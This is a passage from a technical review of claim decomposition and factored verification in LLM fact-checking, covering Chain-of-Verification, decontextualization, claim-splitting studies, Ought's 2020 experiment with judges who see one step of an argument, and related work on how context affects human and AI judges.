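Factor+revise scored highest even though it shows the model the draft again, because by then the model has already answered the verification questions and the draft can't influence its answers. For each fact, another call gives the model the original statement, the verification question and its answer, and the model labels the statement consistent, inconsistent or partly consistent. It needs both the statement and the answer to notice that they disagree. The prompt attributes the answer to "another source", although the same model wrote it.

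The factored variant also shows the model the draft again, but the model must then find the contradictions and rewrite the text in the same call. Separating these tasks raised the FActScore by 7.7 points, more than twice the 2.9 gained by switching from the joint to the factored variant. For biographies, then, the explicit comparison step helped more than answering the questions without the draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues didn't try this step with the joint variant, so it isn't clear how much of the step's benefit depends on answers written without the draft.

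A comparison can also produce false alarms if the question doesn't match the claim. Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate the comparison step with a draft that mentions the 1845 US annexation of Texas. The verification question asks when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is 1836. They expect the model to detect an inconsistency, but both dates are correct, since Texas declared its independence in 1836 and joined the United States nine years later. A model that compared only the dates, without noticing that they belong to different events, would introduce an error into a correct draft.

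### Errors that no single claim contains

George and Stuhlmüller found subtle errors, including summaries that implied a link between two independent findings. A claim-by-claim check can easily miss this kind of error. Suppose a summary states that a supplement improved sleep and that, as a result, students did better in memory tests. If the first call splits this into separate claims about sleep and memory, the source may support both, but no call checks the words "as a result". George and Stuhlmüller had a better chance of catching such links in the research summaries, where they checked whole sentences, but they could still miss a link between two sentences.

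Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built a benchmark of such errors in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They took summaries of books and TV episodes and put true events in a misleading order. In their opening example, Mike was violent towards Amy, and she later left him and went out with John. The altered version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

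Their measure is, in effect, the percentage of cases in which a checker scores an accurate text higher than a misleading one, so guessing scores 50. GPT-4o mini scored 50.5 when it checked the facts separately and 64.2 when it read the whole text. Zheng and colleagues kept the separate checks and added a call that puts the events in order, which raised the score to 65.3. The checker had the source in every case, but the separate fact checks didn't show it how the draft was arranged, so hiding the draft removed evidence in this example.

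Checking a draft's claims one by one also can't show what the draft leaves out. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) asked models to compare answers with a reference. Every method used a single call, so the results show the effect of splitting an answer into claims, not of checking them in separate calls. In one test, half of the answers contained only part of the reference. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 77.8% of the time when it listed and checked the claims in the answer, and 85.0% when it judged the answer as a whole. When it instead listed the claims in the reference and checked whether the answer covered them, it was right 97.5% of the time.

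Listing the answer's claims did better on common misconceptions, where the problem is a false statement rather than an omission. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 97.5% with this method and 94.5% when it judged the answer as a whole. The ranking also depends on whether an omission counts as a fault. Zhang labeled 60 answers by hand, treating incomplete ones more leniently, and listing the answer's claims scored slightly higher on these labels.

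Other errors arise when the model extracts the claims. *VeriFact* (2025) finds that extraction often omits or truncates facts that span several sentences. *DecMetrics* describes a worse case, in which the model turns a false claim into a true one while splitting the text. The corrected claim then passes the check, and the mistake stays in the draft. For this reason, Oukelmoun and colleagues instruct the extracting model to copy claims word for word.

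### Separate checks with newer models

Checking every claim in a separate call is slow. For an average response of 14 sentences, VeriScore makes about 60 model and search requests and takes about 100 seconds. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) tried to do the same work in one call. When given search results and a few examples, GPT-4o missed 71% of the claims that VeriScore had found, and its scores correlated only weakly with VeriScore's (0.33).

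An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did much better after training on VeriScore's output. Its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's, and it ran 6.6 times as fast. A model can therefore learn to check many claims in one context, even if prompting alone isn't enough. But VeriScore provided both the training data and the standard for comparison, so the result shows how well one call can imitate separate calls, not which approach is more accurate.

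Models from 2026 may benefit less from separate checks. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grade texts such as student essays and chatbot replies. Each call covered either one criterion or the whole rubric and always included the text being graded. Researchers often recommend separate judgments to prevent a halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on others.

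The choice between separate calls and the whole rubric did not change the study's main conclusions, although separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the three models with Jev, a much cheaper classifier that returns only probabilities. The models' accuracy differed significantly from Jev's in 8 of 27 comparisons with separate calls and in 7 with the whole rubric.

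They also looked at the errors Jev was most confident about on criteria with graded levels. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time with separate calls and 96.8% with the whole rubric. Independent errors would have matched about half as often. A fresh context removes the influence of earlier text, but it doesn't make the model's judgment independent.

The benefit of hiding a draft's history also looks smaller in a test of Claude Opus 4.6. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts, and had the model review them. In a fresh session that contained only the finished work, the model's F1 score, which is lowered by both missed errors and false alarms, was 28.6%. A single review in the session that had produced the work scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second review in that session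 scored 21.7%. Song first reported a clear advantage for the fresh session over the single review too, but withdrew that conclusion after excluding a run with unverifiable records.

Song's reviewers read each piece as a whole, so the study doesn't test claim-by-claim checking. The errors were also planted, and a model may be less likely to repeat or defend these than errors it made itself. Even the fresh reviewer found only 27% of the planted errors.

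A checker that finds more errors isn't always more useful. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own answers detected the most errors but also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but was the only one to improve accuracy significantly. It made 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review. The false alarms did little harm only because the model that wrote the answers kept its correct answer after 15 of 18 mistaken rejections.

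## Rewriting claims so that they can be checked alone

Checking each claim in a separate call, as Factored Verification does, works only if the claim makes sense in that call. A checker that gets "He won it twice" can't tell who won what, even if it has a good source to search. Decontextualization repairs this kind of context loss by having a person or model use the surrounding text to rewrite the claim so that a reader can understand it without that text.

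*Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) defines this kind of rewriting, and later studies build on its definition. The rewritten sentence must make sense on its own and be true in exactly the cases where the original is true in context. Most edits are small. The rewriter replaces a pronoun, completes a partial name, adds a phrase such as "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival", or deletes a word such as "therefore" that points back to an earlier sentence.

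### A useful rewrite and a harmful one

Suppose an answer about the racing driver Jim Clark mentions the Formula One world championship and then adds, "He won it twice." Replacing the two pronouns gives "Jim Clark won the Formula One world championship twice", which a checker can look up and confirm. This claim needs no further description of Clark, because the championship identifies him. "Jim Clark was born in 1936" needs "the racing driver" added, because another Jim Clark, who co-founded Netscape, was born in 1944. Other claims need a condition. "All taxes must be paid by April 15" needs "in the US", because it is wrong for most of the world.

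Now suppose the model adds years to the claim and writes that Clark won the championship twice, in 1963 and 1964. The answer didn't give the years, and Clark's second title came in 1965. The checker would reject the rewritten claim although the original was true, and anyone looking for the mistake in the answer wouldn't find it.

The rewriter can also copy in a mistake from elsewhere in the answer. If an earlier sentence wrongly said that Clark was English, the rewrite might begin "The English driver Jim Clark". The checker would then find a real error but attribute it to the wrong sentence.

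*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) measures how often claims go beyond their source. It compares four methods that use GPT-4o to split and rewrite sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers. With Claimify, the paper's own method, 99.0% of the claims followed from the original sentence, its context and the user's question, compared with 89.1% for DnD, a prompt that splits and rewrites in one step. GPT-4o was also used to judge whether the claims followed, and its judgments differed from the researchers' on 5 of the 80 they checked.

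### How much to add

In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) describe two competing requirements. A claim should contain enough to identify the people and events it is about, and as little else as possible. In one of their examples, a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson states that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim identifies her only by name, it looks true because the checker finds a document about a different Ann Jansson. Adding "the Swedish footballer" exposes the error. If the claim also included her date of birth and club, the checker would need a document with all of these details, and few documents have them.

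"Molecular Facts" (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) recommends choosing, among the rewrites that keep a claim's meaning, the one that the largest number of documents could fully support. It calls the result a molecular fact, in contrast to the "atomic" facts that come from splitting a text as finely as possible.

They tested this on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. The checker got credit only if it reached the same verdict as human annotators and relied on a document about the right person. They also inspected 25 rewrites from each method by hand.

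| Version of the claim | Average words | Accuracy, all claims (%) | Accuracy, unsupported claims (%) | Rewrites that add too much (%) | Rewrites still ambiguous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split only | 7.6 | 68.7 | 22.4 | – | – |
| Cautious rewrite | 9.9 | 73.4 | 31.9 | 0 | 76 |
| Molecular fact | 15.0 | 74.7 | 38.8 | 24 | 24 |
| Simple rewrite | 15.6 | 76.2 | 33.6 | 56 | 28 |

Every kind of rewriting helped. The checker caught the most unsupported claims when they were rewritten as molecular facts, but it still accepted about six in ten unsupported claims. The simple rewrite had the best overall accuracy, even though more than half of the inspected rewrites contained unnecessary details. Such details don't lower accuracy on this test if they are in the documents.

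In a separate experiment, Gunjal and Durrett tested whether such details can make a supported claim look unsupported. They had a model write evidence that supported the original claim but left out a detail the rewrite had added. For example, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about a *compilation* album, and the evidence gave the year without mentioning that the album was a compilation. In total, 1.7% of the cautious rewrites and 9.6% of the simple ones could be wrongly rejected in this way. Over 15 independent claims, the chance of at least one such case is 23% at the lower rate and 78% at the higher.

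Matching human rewrites takes more than resolving pronouns. In *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning*, Deng, Chen and Vlachos (2025) compared models' rewrites with human ones using SARI, which measures how closely the edits match. A model that only replaced unclear references scored 0.41, and GPT-4o with a plain prompt scored 0.37. GPT-4o scored 0.50 when it first had to identify the unclear parts of the sentence and find the text that explained them. An older model trained on 11,000 examples from the same dataset scored 0.52.

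A good rewrite can score low because a sentence can have several good rewrites, and a high-scoring rewrite may still contain more than it needs. Deng and colleagues illustrate their method with a sentence about who designed "the copper statue". Their rewrite names the Statue of Liberty but adds that it stands on Liberty Island in New York Harbor, which is irrelevant to who designed it.

### When missing context changes the verdict

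Metropolitansky and Larson propose a more practical standard, on which missing context matters only if adding it would change the checker's verdict. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" might come from a podcast about electric vehicles. Without that context, a checker might find that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare and call the claim false. By contrast, "The court helped secure Bush's presidency" does not name the court, but a checker would easily identify it.

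To apply this standard, they wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions, and compared the verdicts. With Google searches, the verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.0% of claims, depending on which method produced them. In another 7.9% to 9.8%, the checker accepted both versions, but the evidence it found for the shorter claim did not support the fuller one. Such a verdict may be correct only by chance, as when a claim is about "Miller", the architect of an immigration policy, but the evidence is a page about a man who designs buildings.

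Some verdicts may have changed because the fuller version of the claim included a detail that no document mentions, so the figures don't show that one claim in eight was too short. But even with careful rewriting prompts, many verdicts still depend on how much context the claim includes.

Claimify produces no claim when the context doesn't settle what a sentence means and readers would probably disagree about it. This happened for 3.2% of sentences with GPT-4o. When Claimify adds something that the sentence only implied, it puts the addition in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that readers can see which words it added.

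### Showing the checker both versions

Once a rewrite has added background, it is unclear which part of the sentence the checker should judge. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2025) therefore gives the checker both the subclaim to judge and a fuller, rewritten sentence that explains what the subclaim refers to. In the Jim Clark example, the checker would judge only whether he won the championship twice. If the fuller sentence wrongly called him English, that shouldn't count against the subclaim.

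*DnDScore* also measures how much the choice of method affects a text's factuality score, the share of its subclaims that the checker accepts. Scores ranged from 33.0% to 61.5%. Rewriting the subclaims after splitting raised the score by almost 13% compared with splitting alone, although the number of subclaims stayed the same. Rewriting the sentences before splitting them produced more subclaims, because the added background was also split into claims. The highest score came from judging those subclaims with the rewritten sentence as context.

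A higher score is not necessarily more accurate, because the fuller sentence may help the checker find the right evidence or may make a false subclaim sound more plausible, as a visible draft did in Chain-of-Verification. Comparing the verdicts with human labels would show which is happening. Until someone does this, a developer who compares two models on factuality should at least use the same splitting and rewriting method for both, because a change of method could easily affect the scores more than a real difference between the models.

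### When splitting helps a fact-checker

If small claims need this much repair, it may be better not to split the text so finely. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2025) tested when splitting improves fact-checking. Their program split a text, searched for evidence on each piece, scored each piece from 0 to 1, and combined the scores into one verdict. For comparison, it also checked each text whole.

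The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50. The splitting prompts come from three earlier systems. VeriScore's prompt keeps only claims that a checker could verify. FActScore's prompt splits text the most finely, into about four pieces per Wikipedia claim and nine per ChatGPT answer.

| Texts and checking model | Whole text | VeriScore prompt | WiCE prompt | FActScore prompt |
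|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

There were only 184 ChatGPT answers, so gaps of two or three points in the lower rows could easily be due to chance. MiniCheck's 8.9-point drop on Wikipedia claims with the finest split is less likely to be due to chance.

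Hu and colleagues explain the mixed results as a trade-off. In simplified form, the gain from splitting is

*A*(pieces) × (1 − *E*) − *A*(whole) × (1 − *e*),

where *A* is the checker's accuracy on texts of that size, *e* is the error rate of a single search, and *E* is the combined error rate of the splitting and all the searches. Take *e* = 0.05 and *E* = 0.15 for illustration. A weak checker that improves from 0.60 on whole texts to 0.80 on pieces gains 11 points. A strong one that improves from 0.85 to 0.90 loses about 4, because it had little trouble with the whole text. Hu and colleagues didn't measure the two error rates, so the formula describes their explanation but doesn't test it.

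They tested how the best number of claims depends on the length of the text. They joined sentences from Copilot answers into texts of one to nine sentences and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, the F1 score fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For texts of five sentences, the score rose from 0.75 without splitting to 0.86 with three claims, then fell to 0.79 with nine. At every length, the best number of claims was no higher than the number of sentences.

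Splitting can also change how readily a checker accepts a text without making the checker better at telling true from false. MiniCheck accepted 38% of the accurate ChatGPT answers when it read them whole and 81% after the finest split, but its balanced accuracy barely changed. On the longer Copilot answers, which the finest split broke into an average of 58 pieces, the share of accurate answers that GPT-4o-mini accepted fell from 84% to 17%. Hu and colleagues combined the pieces' scores using the harmonic mean, which probably contributed to this drop. Under that rule, nine pieces scored at 1 and one at 0.05 give 0.34, below the cutoff of 0.5.

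Other studies also fail to find a single best claim size. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting claims barely changed GPT-4's performance, at two to four times the cost. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) finds that checkers often do best when claims are not split as finely as possible, and trains a small model to choose how far to split them for a given checker. But claims can also be too large. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) includes an error analysis in which a checker accepted statements with several parts after finding evidence for only some of the parts.

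Each subclaim also needs its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting claims improved performance only when each subclaim came with evidence selected for it. Giving every subclaim the same evidence, chosen for the whole claim, could make performance worse.

### Errors that splitting introduces

Hu and colleagues examined cases where the checker was right about the whole text and wrong after splitting. They found four kinds of error:

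- **Omission.** A text states that France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis *because of* criticism by Imran Khan, then Pakistan's prime minister. The pieces mention the visas and some deportations but not the reason.
- **Ambiguity.** A sentence about the discovery of the tuberculosis bacterium yields the piece "The bacterium was discovered in 1882", which doesn't identify the bacterium.
- **Over-decomposition.** An answer about a Russian fighter jet yields "I am an AI language model" as a claim to check.
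- **Altered meaning.** A text makes the false claim that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank. The pieces state that they did *not*, so a checker would accept them.

Rewriting directly addresses only ambiguity, although a careful rewriter can also restore a missing reason. The FActScore prompt produced more over-decomposition and the VeriScore prompt produced more omissions, so changing the prompt to avoid one error may increase the other. GPT-4o classified these errors and agreed with human reviewers on 83% of a sample of 100.

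Having a model look for these errors and revise the pieces raised GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on ChatGPT answers from 57.9% to 67.0% with the FActScore prompt, only 1.7 points above checking the answers whole. The revising model could also mark a text as needing no splitting, so some of the improvement may have come from undoing the split.

### What rewriting cannot restore

The definition of decontextualization deliberately excludes what a sentence implies without stating. Choi and colleagues give the example of someone who asks whether Croatia has ever won the football World Cup and is told that its best result was reaching the 2018 final. The reply implies "no", which is the answer to the question. A correct rewrite names the team and the competition, but it doesn't have to preserve that implied answer.

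A rewrite can also lose emphasis. "*She* didn't take the money" suggests that somebody else did, while "She didn't *take* the money" suggests that someone gave it to her. Replacing "she" with a name can satisfy the definition and still lose these suggestions. With irony, the rewriter has to choose a reading. If a reviewer writes "Brilliant, another delay", the rewriter could record it literally as praise or, more sensibly, as annoyance. The checker then has to trust the rewriter's interpretation, which may be what is in dispute. The arrangement of a text can also mislead even when every sentence is true, as Zheng and colleagues showed, and rewriting a single sentence cannot fix that.

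Sometimes the context is too large to fit in a sentence. Choi and colleagues' annotators judged that about 10% of Wikipedia sentences could not stand alone after minor edits, often because they were part of a story or relied heavily on the sentences before them. The figure is low because the researchers chose Wikipedia after a pilot study found news and literary text much harder, and because they left out plot summaries. Even within Wikipedia, articles on medicine and mathematics were harder than those on popular history.

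In other cases, the information isn't in the text. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" needs a date, but many texts don't give one. Metropolitansky and Larson note that rejecting every such sentence would leave too few claims to check.

A claim can also be clear while the evidence for it is spread over a long text. "The doctor lies to his patients throughout the novel" only needs the names of the doctor and the book added, but to judge it, a checker has to compare what the doctor tells people in one chapter with what he does in others. Re-grounding, which here means giving the checker the novel, supplies the evidence if the checker has time to read it. A short quotation may be worse than none, because a scene in which the doctor seems honest can mislead a checker who hasn't read the later chapter that exposes him.

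## Human judges who see one step of an argument

People who judge a claim from short quotations can make the same mistake as a checker who reads only the scene where the doctor seems honest. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues), published by Ought in January 2020, reports an experiment on this that involved no language models. Participants judged arguments about film reviews, and each was meant to see only one step of an argument, without the other steps or the review. Together they could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, but they disagreed so much that the results depend heavily on how their judgments are combined.

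### Claim trees

An expert read a whole review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a root claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false, and in either case argued for it using subclaims and quotes from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, picked rebuttal quotes to undermine each step.

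Ought calls the result a claim tree and made three versions of each. At depth 0, participants saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they saw the root claim with supporting and rebuttal quotes. At depth 2, some participants saw the root claim, its subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was given those quotes.

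The main analysis covers 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. At depth 2 they contain 207 steps, or about four per tree. Participants made 2,722 judgments across the three depths, 1,552 of them at depth 2, and at least four people judged each step.

### The weakest-link rule

The researchers took a chosen percentile of the judgments for each step. For example, if the judgments were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile would be 17.5%. A step passed if the value at that percentile was above a threshold, and a tree counted as valid only if every step passed.

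This weakest-link rule makes sense for an argument in which one bad step can ruin the conclusion. It also suited Ought's priority of avoiding false positives (false claims that the method accepts). But the rule makes true claims easy to reject because, as with the yes-or-no checks in Factored Verification, one mistaken rejection fails the whole tree.

The rule also assumes that every false claim has at least one step that looks weak to a judge who sees only that step. If every step looks sound on its own, the tree passes no matter how many people judge it.

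### Results with the best settings

In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims the method accepted. The rows for depths 0 and 1 cover all 51 trees the experts built.

| Version of the tree | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
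| Depth 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Participants who saw only the root claim did no better than chance. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. Any success at greater depth therefore came from the evidence in the tree, not from what people already knew about the films.

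At depth 2, the method classified 34 of 49 claims correctly, while calling every claim false would have been correct for 25. Depth 1, which had no subclaims, did nearly as well, and Ought does not claim that the two depths differ. Some depth-2 judges also had more text, with up to 400 characters of subclaims compared with 200 characters of quotes for depth-1 judges.

### Other settings give worse results

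The researchers chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data. For each depth, they looked for the settings that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 0.80. At depth 2, these were the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. In a tree with about 32 judgments, the 1st percentile is close to the lowest judgment, so the tree passed only if almost nobody rated any step below 23%.

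Other settings for the same depth-2 judgments gave these results:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

With a threshold of 50%, which a researcher might well have chosen in advance, four in ten accepted claims were false. The precision of 0.91 is based on only eleven accepted trees. Accepting one more false claim would have lowered it to 0.83, and its 95% interval, ignoring the fitting, is about 0.59 to almost 1.

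Such a low percentile probably worked because the judges were inclined to believe what they read. The average judgment was above 50% for most steps, including steps about false claims that the experts had made up. When most judges lean towards acceptance, one judge's strong doubt is informative. But the same setting would be harsher with more judges, because the lowest of fifty judgments tends to be lower than the lowest of seven.

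A very weak step was still a useful warning, though most false claims didn't have one. When the researchers took the 25th percentile of the judgments on each step, 9 of the 25 false claims had a step below 25%, compared with 1 of the 24 true claims.

### Quotes that mislead without the review

To study the errors, the researchers used the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold. One problem they found was that a short quote *q* could be strong evidence for a false claim *S*:

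P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6

Here P(*S* | *q*) is the probability of the claim given the quote. With the full text of the review, *t*, the claim became very unlikely:

P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

The odds go from better than 3 to 2 in favor of the claim to worse than 9 to 1 against it, so the rest of the review must shift them by a factor of more than 13. A judge who sees only the quote and rates the claim at 60% has reasoned correctly. A more careful judge would give the same answer, because the quote leaves out the information that refutes the claim.

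One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". "Kids" and "brats" could describe teenagers, but the reviewer used them for immature people in their twenties. The review makes this fairly clear, for example by mentioning that one activist is a college graduate, but no short passage states it outright.

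The second expert had 200 characters to rebut a step. A 300-character quote would have been enough in some trees, but in others the relevant context was scattered over the whole review, which could be 5,000 characters long. Irony and figurative language made this worse, because the literal reading was often more plausible without the surrounding text.

Ought proposed, but had not yet tried, letting the second expert write rebuttals as claims, each with its own supporting quotes and a possible rebuttal. A rebuttal such as "One of the activists has graduated from college" is shorter than most of the quotes and would probably have changed many judges' minds. But judges can verify a quote's wording, while they would have to trust a written rebuttal or check it in a further step.

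### Missing evidence that judges overlooked

Nine trees with false claims passed under these settings, although the precision in the table implies eight. The researchers listed every cause that contributed substantially, so a tree can appear more than once:

| Cause | Trees |
|---|---|
| Judges didn't notice that part of a claim had no evidence | 8 |
| A step was too complex | 8 |
| The evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 |
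| The root claim was not clearly false | 3 |
| The rebuttal quotes were poorly chosen | 2 |

The judges therefore erred more often because they missed a gap in the argument than because of misleading quotes of the "activists" kind. One root claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's political statements, its criticism of Chinese Communism, its politically charged reception, and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading despite the ban. Together they seem to establish the root claim, but none of them states that the *political statement* was what pleased the reviewer, who was in fact pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history.

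The judges could not have known from the quotes that the activists were adults, but they could have noticed that the subclaims about China left a gap. Even without the review, a person can see that excitement about a film is not the same as excitement about its politics. The review would still have made this mistake easier to spot. The second expert couldn't point it out because no quote in the review describes a flaw in somebody else's argument.

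The counts don't show whether the gaps or the complexity did more harm. Seven of the nine trees had both problems, which makes sense because a gap is easier to miss in a complicated step. Shorter steps might help with both, but they require larger trees, and under the weakest-link rule each extra step is another chance to reject a true claim.

People are not always worse at noticing what is absent. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI drafts of messages to patients and caught omissions about as often as outright errors, between a quarter and a third of each. The study included only 20 physicians and 18 drafts, and only four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The physicians were also looking for information missing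 from a message, which is a different task from looking for a missing link in an argument.

The AI judges that Fox and colleagues tested had particular trouble with omissions. Eight judge designs compared flawed clinical notes with their correct versions. They ranked the pair correctly 79% to 94% of the time when the flawed note had something added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it had something left out, where 50% is chance. Detection of omissions improved when a model first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still found only 37% of the notes with omissions.

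A similar procedure might have helped Ought's judges. A judge asked to find support for each part of the claim about China would have had to look for evidence that the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular, and would have found none. Nobody has tested this on Ought's trees.

### True claims that judges rejected

The same settings rejected 12 of the 24 true claims. In six cases, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous to make a convincing small tree. In five, it was debatable whether the root claim was true. The other causes were faults in the trees, such as vague claims, weak evidence and unnecessarily specific subclaims, each of which affected three cases. Mistakes by the experts, who had read everything, contributed substantially to eight of the 12 rejections and so partly explain the low recall.

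A few short quotes can't convey evidence that is spread across a passage, even if each quote is accurate and well chosen. One film review describes a woman called Ruth who endures a racist at the nursing home where she works, a truck that belches smoke in a traffic jam, and a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole shows that the reviewer likes the film, but no single sentence does. The researchers hoped that larger trees could include such evidence.

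Judges can misread both the quotes about the activists and the paragraph about Ruth because the meaning depends on text they can't see. The resulting errors are opposite, so a judge who became more skeptical to avoid being fooled by the quotes would wrongly reject more claims like the one about Ruth.

### No group saw the whole argument

The experiment doesn't measure how much the isolation reduced accuracy. Every group of judges saw either a bare claim or one step of a tree. No group judged the same claims with the complete tree or the complete review. The experts had read the review, but they can't serve as a comparison because their beliefs were the standard of correctness.

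Adding those two groups would have separated two kinds of context loss. The complete tree would show judges how the steps fit together, as in most proposals for debate, where the judge reads the entire exchange. But if none of the quotes revealed that the activists were adults, judges could learn this only from the full review. If judges with the full review had also scored 0.69, the errors would have come from unclear claims or careless judging, and isolation would have had little effect. If they had scored 0.95, most of the single-step judges' errors would have come from what they couldn't see.

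Other features of the experiment also make the result hard to generalize. The same Ought employee wrote both the claim and the tree, with instructions to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree. The claims were close to the text, so the results provide little evidence about arguments that need longer chains of inference. Isolation was also imperfect, because many participants judged several steps of the same tree. The researchers avoided this where they could and excluded judgments that participants reported as contaminated.

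Owain Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) announced that Ought planned to move on to deeper trees and collections of books. The researcher Wei Dai later commented that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no update since. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that oversight methods based on decomposition assume one person can judge each subtask correctly, and calls it an open question to what extent the subtasks of alignment research are easier to judge than the whole.

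### Experiments that varied what the judge could see

Researchers in other fields have directly compared judgments of isolated parts with judgments of the whole, which Ought's experiment did not do. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators to choose between a human and a machine translation of Chinese news. The translators judged some texts as whole articles and others as single sentences in random order. When they compared the translations with the Chinese original, they preferred the machine translation 50% of the time for single sentences and 37% of the time for whole articles.

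Judges who saw one sentence at a time could not have caught some of the machine's errors, because these errors, like those in the texts with events in a misleading order, were in the relation between sentences. In an article about an app, the human translator always called it "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine used three different names. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) gives a similar example with the name of a festival.

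Läubli and colleagues had no answer key and assumed that the human translations were better. The machine they tested also translated each sentence separately, so it was especially likely to make errors visible only in the whole article. The effect may be smaller for newer systems. Kim (2025) found in *Context Is Ubiquitous, but Rarely Changes Judgments* that context is everywhere in translation but not all of it affects people's judgments, and suggested that earlier estimates of how many sentences need context may partly reflect the methods used.

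Withholding one kind of context can do little harm if the judge still has another. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Picinini and Castilho (2025) had four translators rate machine translations into Portuguese, first without the English original and a week later with it. They could read the whole translated text both times. The average rating was 3.7 out of 5 without the original and 3.8 with it, and the average number of errors found rose from 24 to 29. One text about the Great Wall of China used three different Portuguese words for "wall", which a reader could spot without seeing the original. With only four translators, whose error counts without the original ranged from 6 to 46, the study could easily have missed a moderate harm.

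More context also takes time to read. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021) reports that raters agreed more in their judgments of documents when they could see the whole text while judging each segment, but they took up to 68% longer per segment.

Context has a larger effect on judgments of tone. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021), crowd workers labeled the same tweets with and without the preceding messages. They called 18% of the tweets abusive without those messages and 10% with them. The correlation between swearing and an abusive label fell from 0.77 to 0.39. Without context, workers apparently relied on the most conspicuous words, much as Ought's judges may have relied on "kids" and "brats".

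Missing context can cause errors in either direction. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) describes an earlier study of 250 comments by Wikipedia editors in which context changed 5% of the labels, mostly from harmless to toxic. A judge without context therefore can't compensate just by being stricter or more lenient.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) came closer to Ought's task. In this study, 15 experts judged 80 individual claims from AI-written research reports, each with its citations and excerpts from the sources. Claims from one system, Elicit, often confused them. When the researchers excluded that system, the experts agreed with a language model 75% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements across all systems, the model judged the claim fully supported and the expert did not. These experts were evidently harder to convince than Ought's participants,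 but the study had no group that judged the same claims with the full reports.

### Confidence with half the information

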